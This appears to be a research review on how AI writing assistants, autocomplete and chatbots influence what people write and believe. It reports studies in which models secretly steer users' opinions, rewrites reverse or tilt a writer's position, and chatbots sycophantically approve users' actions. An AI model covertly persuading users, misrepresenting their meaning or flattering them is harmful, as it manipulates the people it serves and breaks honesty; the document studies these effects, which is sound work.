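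The suggestions made the conversations more polite and improved their reported quality and reciprocity, but did not systematically change their content or people's views on gun policy. This is the best evidence that an assistant can soften the tone of an argument without changing the position.

This does not show that ordinary assistants do the same. Argyle and colleagues designed the suggestions to improve tone, and writers always saw their own message beside the alternatives, so they could easily notice if one conceded too much. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a two-page complaint gets a single new version with dozens of changes. The participants were also talking to an opponent who could reply, so they may have had more reason to be polite than someone writing to a landlord who has ignored them.

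Conversations with a chatbot can also change how people feel about each political side without changing their positions much. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that claimed to belong to the user's political side or the other one. When a chatbot defied what people expected of its side, the gap between their feelings towards their own side and towards opponents narrowed, but their views on the issues barely moved. Some of the narrowing came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, rather than warmer towards the other one.

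### Do chatbots moderate people's politics?

In 2026, several commentators argued that ordinary chatbots make their users more moderate. Much of this discussion goes back to Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times that March. He used tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations, and concluded that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left by similar amounts, and Grok towards the centre-right. He reported that this held on average even when the chatbot knew the user's politics.

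James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the analysis, explains in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch had language models, not people, play the users in these conversations, and told half of them what to believe on the basis of the survey. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the old opinion (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%).

This is the same arithmetic as the steering example in the table about the damp petition. The formula assumes that everyone moves 20% of the way towards the chatbot's answer. If that answer is at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a user at 1.0 moves to 0.92 and a user at 0 moves to 0.12, so both become more moderate. This will happen whenever the chatbot's answer is less extreme than the user's. The analysis can therefore show where the chatbots' answers lie, but not whether real people would move towards them. Burn-Murdoch based the 20% on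 an experiment with human participants, but Rosen-Birch objects that the chatbots in that experiment were told to persuade.

The scale is also open to dispute. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, describes an exchange with Burn-Murdoch about the survey and concludes that its questions accentuated the differences between Democrats and Republicans. The blogger reads the "far left" end of the scale as roughly the position of Barack Obama. If so, some of the people the chatbots appeared to draw away from extremism were fairly ordinary Democrats. Burn-Murdoch also found that chatbots almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, a result that does not depend on the scale or the averaging. A petition built on such a claim might well come out weaker, but because the claim is inaccurate rather than because chatbots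 favour moderate positions.

An experiment with real people found no moderation. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel as a control. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. The researchers compared the results with those of earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, discussed the same proposals in small groups and questioned experts.

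About 44% of those who discussed policy with a chatbot said it had changed their views, and average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. But on questions about American politics, the spread of their opinions (the standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 10) rose by 0.11, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel, so it is poor evidence that chatbots polarise people, though better evidence against the idea that they moderate them. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not detectably change after the chatbot conversations.

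A longer experiment shows that assistants might rarely have the chance to moderate a user's position. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. They secretly instructed some users' chatbots to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After five weeks, only a third of these users had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, and the share reached 60% by the end.

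Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. A chatbot can shift people away from their starting position by arguing with them directly, but most everyday use gives it little chance to. Advocacy writing is an exception, since a tenant who asks for help with a petition has already raised the subject and may spend an hour on it.

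## How autocomplete suggestions change what writers think

Everyday chatbot conversations seldom touch on any particular political issue, but autocomplete suggestions are always about whatever the person is writing about. Someone drafting a petition about damp is shown suggested sentences about damp at every pause. If those sentences favour one side, latent persuasion could change the writer's opinion as well as the petition, and that influence would continue after the petition was finished.

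The idea that autocomplete suggestions change what writers think goes back to an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which 1,506 people in the United States replied to a Reddit-style post about social media. About a third wrote unaided. The others used a GPT-3 assistant with hidden instructions to explain why social media is good for society or why it is bad.

When the model was instructed only once, at the start, to favor one side, its suggestions switched to the other side if the writer argued strongly for it. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges then found that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with only 62% of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the writer had begun.

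Five hundred judges labelled the posts. People writing unaided argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and that it is good in 28%. People who wrote with an assistant, whether favourable or critical of social media, were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the assistant's position.

The assistants changed people's opinions less than they changed the posts. In the later survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations and the posts by about 0.5, so some people probably wrote things they did not come to believe. The change in opinion was still more than half the 0.36 that Velez and colleagues obtained from a chatbot openly arguing against the user, although the issue and the questions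 were different. Participants might have been trying to give the answers the researchers wanted, but only about 14% guessed that the study could be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

### Harder topics and earlier opinions

The social media study covered one topic, which the researchers chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it. They also did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, in case stating an opinion made people stick to it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people.

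In the first experiment, which Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

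People who had used autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer, on a scale from 1 to 5, to the position its suggestions supported than people who had written unaided. That is about half the distance between "not sure" and the next answer. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

About 30% of the people offered suggestions did not accept a single word, yet their opinions also shifted toward the AI's position. This result is surprisingly strong because people who disagree with suggestions should be more likely to refuse them, and in the social media study, people whose views opposed the assistant's did accept fewer. Their disagreement should have made this group's average opinion look further from the AI's position.

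The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task, then randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution bans cruel and unusual punishment.

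People who wrote with autocomplete suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while those who wrote unaided did not. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, this happened on every topic studied, not only on mild questions like the value of social media.

Roughly three quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers therefore told some participants before they started that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately after they finished writing. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the advance warning to work, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. The pop-ups that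 Röttger and colleagues tested also failed, though they were meant to change which text people accepted, not what they believed.

### What writers do when a suggestion appears

Bhat and colleagues analysed interviews and logs that help explain why people did not notice. The logs come from the original social media experiment, so they are not independent evidence for its results, but the interviews were new, and each followed a session with a similarly biased assistant.

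A suggestion's first effect was to distract the writer. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one trained writer, who began typing faster to stop suggestions from appearing.

The writers next decided whether to accept the text, mostly based on whether they agreed with it. They accepted many suggestions as long as these did not contradict what they meant to say. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another read every suggestion in full at first, came to trust the assistant after about four sentences, and then pressed the tab key to accept suggestions without reading to the end.

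Finally, people made the accepted text their own by shortening it, swapping "however" for "but", or adding an example from their lives. One writer removed "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms, but they kept the rest of the sentence.

In the logs, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in posts written with it. Each additional suggestion about a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic, including about two that people typed themselves. These word counts probably overstate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete continues what a person has started. Someone already writing about bullying will see more suggestions about it. Comparing the two assistants avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned them at random.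 People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the theory that news coverage influences which issues people think about more than it influences their opinions on those issues. Suppose the person writing the damp petition sees repeated suggestions about what repairs cost landlords. Even if every suggestion is true and the writer agrees with it, the finished petition could give far more space to landlords' costs than the writer had intended.

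Checking each sentence does not protect against this kind of bias, which may be why the warnings failed. Suspicion does help people resist AI influence in some other tasks. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in conversation, it persuaded them less if they saw it as politically biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants sorted tissue samples with help from an AI that made mistakes, and a warning about its errors made them less likely to pick up its bias. Both tasks involve an answer that could be wrong, so a suspicious person has something to reject, but a writer who has been warned and then sees a true sentence about loneliness has nothing to reject.

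### Why opinions might follow

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience explains some of the assistant's effect on what people wrote, but not all of it. The assistant shifted the opinion in the post by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But accepting suggestions also shortens the task, so quick writers would show a larger effect even if nobody was trying to save effort.

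The logs are better evidence against the idea that writers shifted their positions because accepting suggestions was convenient. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent so much time reading suggestions. Convenience also does not explain why survey answers changed, or why people who accepted no suggestions shifted their positions too.

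Participants who read the suggestions may have learned something from them. One interviewee said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without help. Participants also respected the assistant. Among those whose position the suggestions supported, 84% called it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those on the other side said it was not knowledgeable.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that information is the main explanation, because the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This is weak evidence, since a single good argument can persuade someone at once. The later study's comparison between autocomplete and a list of arguments is more informative, because the list should have worked about as well if the arguments alone were responsible. In Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too*, Choi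 Kiyeong, a former engineering professor at Seoul National University, singled out this comparison as the interesting part of the study, because it is no surprise that eloquent text can persuade people.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues infer that part of autocomplete's influence comes from people putting the AI's views into their own writing. But the list of arguments they compared it with also differed in how people read it. People saw the list before they began to write and could skim it, whereas autocomplete offers arguments one at a time, when the writer is looking for something to say. Researchers could separate the effects of reading and writing by showing suggestions at the cursor without letting anyone accept them.

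The inference relies on a finding, usually called self-persuasion, that people come to believe what they say or write. In two studies from the 1950s, Janis and King had people improvise a speech for a view they opposed. Their opinions moved further towards that view than those of people who heard such a speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments.

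Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, offered a different explanation. They had Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then hired some of the students, for either $1 or $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. In a seemingly unrelated interview, the students later rated how enjoyable the tasks had been from −5 to +5. The average was −0.45 among students who were not hired, −0.05 among those paid $20 and +1.35 among those paid $1.

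Their explanation was cognitive dissonance, the tension people feel when their thoughts conflict. Its strength depends on the ratio D/(D + C), where D is the thoughts that conflict with what the person said and C is the reasons they had to say it. Twenty dollars is a good reason to tell a small lie, so C is large and the student feels little tension. A student paid only one dollar has less reason to lie and feels more tension, which they can relieve by deciding that the pegs were quite interesting.

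Cognitive dissonance theory implies that autocomplete should be very persuasive, because nobody is paid or forced to press the tab key. However, a large replication casts doubt on the theory. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write either a neutral essay or one against their own opinion. The second essay was about a rise in tuition fees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Arguing against their own opinion did change people's attitudes. But those who had a free choice about writing the essay changed no more than those who had little choice, although the theory predicts that they would change more. Writing can therefore change opinions, but perhaps not because of dissonance.

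Dissonance also fits autocomplete poorly because the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly accepted sentences they agreed with, so they had little tension to relieve. Williams-Ceci mentions two alternatives. People may infer their opinions from their own behaviour ("I wrote that testing is fair, so I must think so"), or arguing for one side may make that side's arguments come to mind more easily. Psychologists have debated such explanations for decades. Greenwald (1969), in *The open-mindedness of the counterattitudinal role player*, listed five hypotheses and called the matter "poorly understood".

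Self-persuasion does not easily explain the change in opinion among people who accepted no suggestions, since they had not written any of the AI's words. Some interviewees even argued against suggestions they disliked, which should have strengthened their original opinions. The suggestions could still have made one side's arguments easier to recall, but this is hard to distinguish from learning new arguments from them. The evidence that biased autocomplete changes opinions is therefore much better than the evidence about how. Williams-Ceci acknowledges that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

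### Planted opinions and short tests

In these experiments, the researchers chose an opinion and made the model promote it. Jakesch and colleagues used a strong bias to find out how much influence was possible, and they expect most commercial assistants to be less one-sided. Those assistants' influence will depend on the opinions that models express without being told to. But the experiments could underestimate the effect of regular use, because each person wrote only one text with the assistant, while many people use the same one every day.

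Nobody has tested whether the change in opinion lasts for weeks or months. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was "likely transient, inconsequential". Mor Naaman, who co-wrote all three papers, is now more worried. He told Science News that a biased model could affect elections, because "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change a result. That claim goes well beyond what a survey taken just after writing an essay can show. A small shift across millions of users could matter in a close election, but only if it lasted until polling day and changed people's votes. Jakesch and Bhat also co-wrote all three papers, so a replication by a separate group would be valuable too.

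### What a committed advocate can expect

Someone who starts a petition usually has a firmer opinion than a paid participant writing about social media. The average shifts do not show whether people with firm opinions moved less than others. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, points out that three theories of persuasion make competing predictions about how an issue's importance affects self-persuasion. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, committed advocates should hardly move, because they already know what they think. If dissonance causes the shift, they might move more than others, because contradicting a belief that matters to them would be more uncomfortable.

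There is better evidence on how writers respond when the assistant agrees or disagrees with them. In the social media study, people accepted more suggestions from an assistant on their own side. Of these people, 10% noticed that the suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30% of those whose assistant took the other side. More than half of the people in the second group still called the suggestions balanced. People were also more likely to say that the assistant had affected their argument when it agreed with them (34%, compared with about 20% when it disagreed). These figures depend on participants' memory of what they thought before writing, which was slightly biased towards the assistant's position, so some people may have changed their minds and then remembered their new view as the one they had always held.

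For most committed advocates, ordinary autocomplete would probably suggest text that supports their position. The GPT-3 model continued strongly argued text in the writer's direction until the researchers added the second instruction. A commercial assistant has no such instruction, so it would tend to continue a forceful petition in the same direction. It seems unlikely to convert the author to the landlords' cause.

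The assistant could more easily change the writer's reasons. One interviewee who agreed with the assistant that was critical of social media said afterwards that without it they would probably have given a different reason why social media is harmful. An advocate has little cause to question a suggestion that supports their side, even if it makes a point they had never thought important. The person writing the damp petition might start out wanting a repair deadline and end up campaigning mainly for compensation because the assistant kept suggesting it.

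## How rewriting tools tilt posts towards one side

Ordinary assistants, unlike those in the autocomplete experiments, have no hidden instruction to favour one side, so any steering must come from leanings they already have. Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for such leanings in models they had told to preserve the writer's meaning.

The researchers tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Anyone can download eight of them, and the ninth, GPT-5.6 Luna, is a commercial model. The human texts came from two collections that other researchers had already labelled as for or against something. One holds Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other holds single sentences from the web on eight topics, such as gun control, the death penalty and nuclear energy. Abortion appears in both, so there are 13 topics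 in all.

The models had to improve the Twitter posts and turn the web sentences into new posts. They had a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning" and received ordinary requests such as "Improve the following post" or "Make the following post more engaging". LinkedIn offered a similar tool for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

Five classifiers scored each text. Each classifier converted the text into an embedding and compared it with the average embedding of human texts in favour of the topic and the average embedding of human texts against it. The closer a text was to the first average, the nearer its score was to 1. The researchers combined the five scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. They defined the bias of a rewrite as its score minus the original's score. If a rewrite raises a post's score from 0.20 to 0.30, its bias is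 +0.10, even though the post is still against the topic.

The samples had similar numbers of posts from each side where the data allowed, so an average bias well away from zero suggests that the tools steer posts towards one side rather than amplify the positions already in them.

### Which way the posts moved

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, made Twitter posts more favourable to five of the six topics and less favourable to the sixth, atheism. The other models mostly tilted posts the same way, though a few showed no detectable bias on particular topics. The posts that the models drafted from the web sentences leaned towards gun control and marijuana legalisation and against the death penalty.

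In one example, a feminist posted sardonically that wanting a better world apparently "makes me ugly". A small Llama model rewrote this as a post about being "unapologetically beautiful", which kept the writer's position but replaced the joke with a slogan. The score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

Other rewrites reversed the original post's position. One post read "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING", followed by a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model turned it into an earnest warning about Arctic ice with the hashtag #ClimateAction.

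The main results exclude these reversals, which make up a large share of the rewrites on some topics. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that the classifiers scored as having changed sides.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
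| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

Gemma's main estimate for feminism excludes about three fifths of the rewrites of posts opposing feminism, and those are the ones that moved furthest. Including them would increase the tilt, so the estimate understates how strongly the model edits in one direction. Excluding them may still be right for estimating what people would publish, since an opponent of feminism would presumably discard a feminist rewrite.

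GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts, and its few reversals on atheism were mostly in the opposite direction. Better models may therefore steer posts less, but about a fifth of the drafts GPT-5.6 Luna wrote from arguments against gun control still came out in favour of it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model complete a statement about each topic that began with "I believe that". These stated opinions are evidently a poor guide to how a model will edit someone else's post. Their correlation with the bias in the edits was 0.41, which means they account for about a sixth of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but edited posts against it.

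### Leanings in text written from scratch

Several studies have measured what models write when there is no human draft to preserve. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 212 political issues with thousands of writing requests taken from real conversations. Each of the eight models they tested, all from 2024, had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues, counting neutrality as a stance. The defaults were nearly the same across models. The more one-sidedly GPT-4o-mini supported something by default, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text when asked for one.

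Newer models differ more from one another. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 77 requests of the same kinds, translated into Swedish, about 107 proposals relevant to Sweden's 2026 election. ChatGPT's model usually wrote balanced text, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50 of the proposals. Grok's text was also more conservative than the other models' on migration, crime and gender.

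None of the six models mostly opposed any proposal. On average, the five models other than Grok leaned towards both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. This looks more like a habit of arguing for whatever the request mentions than an ideology. Even the "neutral" requests encouraged this habit, because they asked for something like an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most people would read as a request for the case in favour.

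When told that a proposal was a bad idea, all six models argued against it in at least 97% of texts on average. This is reassuring for the tenant with the damp wall and anyone else who states their position plainly. Twitter posts are a harder test because the writer's position may be clear only from a hashtag or sarcasm. A two-page petition gives an assistant much more evidence of the writer's position, so reversals should be rarer than in the table. Smaller tilts could still occur and would be harder to spot.

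### Position or tone?

Tsirtsis and colleagues used combined classifiers, not human readers, to judge the rewritten posts. On the texts written by people, the classifiers were right about 87% of the time for the Twitter posts and 90% for the web sentences, but only about 82% for feminism and for gun control, where the tilts were large. Random mistakes would blur the results without pushing them in one direction. Greater clarity could not explain the tilt either, because it should make opponents' posts read as more strongly opposed.

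However, a change in tone could produce a false tilt. Assistants tend to make text friendlier and more hopeful. If the posts against feminism in the collection are ruder than those in favour, removing the rudeness could raise a post's score without changing its position. This would help explain why Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump, which partisan bias would not easily explain. It could also explain the shift on atheism, since several published examples of posts "against" atheism are devout and uplifting. In one original post, somebody joked that they were scared of becoming a vicar. A more cheerful version, which asked for prayers, moved the score from 0.23 to 0.06, indicating much stronger opposition to atheism.

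The researchers ran one test that counts against this explanation. They told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, in seven steps from one extreme to the other, and had it edit the same posts. As the instructions became more liberal, the edits became more favorable to Clinton and more critical of Trump, so the scores reflect political content as well as mood. But the test cannot show how much of the tilt under ordinary instructions is political, which only human readers could determine.

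In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) did use human readers, but for only one proposition. They had GPT-5.4 write 100 arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Nine people and the model then judged which stance each argument expressed. Individual readers matched the majority of the nine 74% of the time, a figure slightly inflated because their own votes counted towards the majority. GPT-5.4 matched it only 47% of the time, and it classified ordinary disagreement as strong disagreement where most people did not.

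Machine readers can therefore rate text as more extreme than people do, although GPT-5.4 is a different kind of reader from the classifiers that scored the posts. But when GPT-5.4 had to write from the stance "agree", meaning that AI should be abandoned, most human readers also judged all 20 of its arguments to be against abandoning AI, so the scoring is unlikely to explain the reversal. Liu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes mishandle negatives, or that a cautiously worded argument can read as opposition. Either problem could affect a petition to ban or abolish something.

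### How small edits could add up

A slight tilt hardly matters in one post, but it could matter more if many people use the same assistant. They would form their opinions partly from posts it had altered, then write new posts for it to alter again. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this by adding an AI to a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

In the model, each person has an innate opinion between 0 and 1 and updates their current opinion in rounds:

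new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' posts

Stubbornness, λ, is the weight people give to their innate opinion. Someone with λ = 0.3 gives 30% of the weight to that opinion and 70% to the posts they read. Those posts show what their neighbours currently think, x, unless AI has rewritten them, in which case they show the altered stance, f(x).

For the steering assistant from the damp petition, m is 0.8 and the AI's neutral point ν is 0.9. Suppose the neighbours' average opinion is 0.5 and everyone has λ = 0.3.

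The assistant first moves the average post from 0.5 to 0.58, a one-off bias of 0.08. Readers' opinions shift by less than this because they also give weight to their innate opinions. After one round, the average opinion is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.556. People now write from this higher starting point, and the assistant raises their posts again. After the second round, the average opinion is 0.587, a total shift of 0.087, which already exceeds the one-off bias.

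Each round adds 0.56 times as much as the round before, which is the 0.7 weight on neighbours multiplied by the 0.8 weight on the writer's stance. The additions shrink, and their total approaches 0.056 / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.127. This brings the average opinion to about 0.63.

The general result is that the final shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example, this factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.59, and 0.08 × 1.59 again gives 0.127.

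The formula holds only if everyone uses the assistant, everyone is equally stubborn, and the assistant's effect is linear, with m between 0 and 1. Everyone must also have the same total influence on others, which is true among friends who influence each other equally but not in a network where a few celebrities have millions of followers.

Even then, the network amplifies the bias from small edits only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which requires people to take their opinions largely from those around them. In the example, 0.56 is greater than 0.3. If the neighbours were twice as stubborn, with λ = 0.6, the factor would be about 0.59, so the network would shrink the bias and the average would rise by only 0.047.

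### The simulations and what they leave out

To relax some of these conditions, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated discussion on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users with 1.8 million follower links. They gave each simulated user an opinion and a level of stubbornness, and made a fixed share of users pass every post through the assistant. They based the assistant's effect on measured edits by Gemma 3 12B, so the effect no longer had to be linear. In one set of runs on abortion, 40% of users started out in favour, and the long-run average opinion rose as more users adopted the assistant.

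The largest shift in average opinion was 8.9 times the one-off bias, which can still be a modest change if that bias was tiny. In the linear formula, a factor of 8.9 would require people to give their innate opinions no more than about a tenth of the weight. The simulations do not follow that formula exactly, but their shifts also grew as users became less stubborn. The shifts were largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

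The networks and edits are real, but the opinions and stubbornness levels are invented. Gemma 3 12B was also among the models that reversed the most posts, so a less biased assistant would presumably move opinion less. All the adopters use the same assistant. If some used Grok and others ChatGPT, the assistants' tilts might partly cancel out on topics where those models differ.

The model also treats reading as simple averaging. In it, people cannot dismiss a post because it comes from an opponent or sounds like AI, and the news never changes their minds. Adopters never reject a rewrite that misrepresents them. That last assumption is more realistic than it looks, because the British writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues edited so few AI paragraphs.

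The model leaves out some factors that would make the effect larger. Readers in the same British research found AI-assisted text more persuasive than the writer's own, but in the model a post has the same influence whether or not AI has edited it. The model also omits any effect of the altered post on its author, despite evidence of such an effect from the autocomplete experiments. In one extension of the model, people with stronger opinions were less likely to use AI. The stronger this tendency was, the further average opinion moved in the AI's direction, so avoidance by committed campaigners might not protect everyone else.

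In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) presented the work as evidence that small changes "could accumulate across millions of interactions". "Could" is the right word because the study measured a tilt in posts but only calculated what might follow. Nobody has observed opinion in a real community shift this way, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large experiment on a real platform.

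### A tilt from one line of instructions

Platforms can also create a tilt, perhaps without meaning to. X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to add context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and had GPT-5.4 classify the resulting 1,170 claims. Only 35% of the claims about pro-choice posts supported the post's position, compared with most of the claims about pro-life posts. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time and found that the imbalance depended on an instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without this instruction, which does not mention abortion, they could no longer detect a bias. The posts date from 2016 and cover one topic, and explaining a post is different from rewriting it. But companies also write instructions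 for their rewriting tools, and users seldom see them. The researchers doubt that the European Union's AI Act or Digital Services Act would prevent this kind of tilt, because biased edits probably do not count as a "systemic risk" under either law.

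## The case that assistants agree with the user

A rewriting tool receives a post and a short instruction, but many people with a grievance may talk it over with a chatbot before they write anything. The tenant might describe the damp, the four phone calls and the coughing, ask "Am I being unreasonable?", and only then ask for a letter. If the chatbot mirrors the tenant's view and says the landlord is to blame, the tenant will start the letter with more conviction.

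Agreement is often correct. A landlord who leaves a child's bedroom damp for months is probably in the wrong, and a chatbot that agrees with the tenant about this has given good advice. The chatbot is sycophantic if it would have agreed just as readily with a tenant who was mistaken. It usually hears only one side of a dispute, so it has little evidence for telling the two cases apart.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

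Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models' rate of affirming users' actions was 49 percentage points higher. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, Reddit users and professional columnists endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases, compared with just under 90% for the models. Even the least agreeable model was 38 points above the human figure, according to The Decoder.

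These rates count only replies that clearly approved or clearly disapproved. The typical model gave such a reply to only 885 of the questions, or about three in ten. When models did judge the user outright, they nearly always approved.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had condemned all of these posters, but the models excused them 51% of the time. According to a preprint of the same work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models could give only a verdict for or against the poster, so random guessing would have excused 50%. This result cannot show whether the models were flattering the posters or just judging badly. To find out, the researchers would also need to test posts by people the forum had cleared and see whether the models condemned them as often as they excused the others.

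### What agreement does to someone in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as ordinary commercial models do.

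The table shows the difference between people who received approval and those who received disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair the conflict combines apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the AI's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
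| Imagined dispute, varying the adviser's supposed identity | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the whole story and had presumably already formed a view. A warm, human tone did not change the effects. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

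Participants also rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the approving chatbot more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral group. Part of the difference must come from the disapproving replies, which could have made people doubt themselves and want to apologise. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. That is a reasonable justification for omitting the group, but it leaves the separate effects of approving and disapproving replies unknown.

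Two of the same researchers later worked on a study that did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed conflicts with an AI. After one conversation, those with the sycophantic version blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral version, and were no worse at considering the other person's point of view. These measures differ from belief in being right, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other. But the comparison suggests that much of the effect in the table could come from the disapproval.

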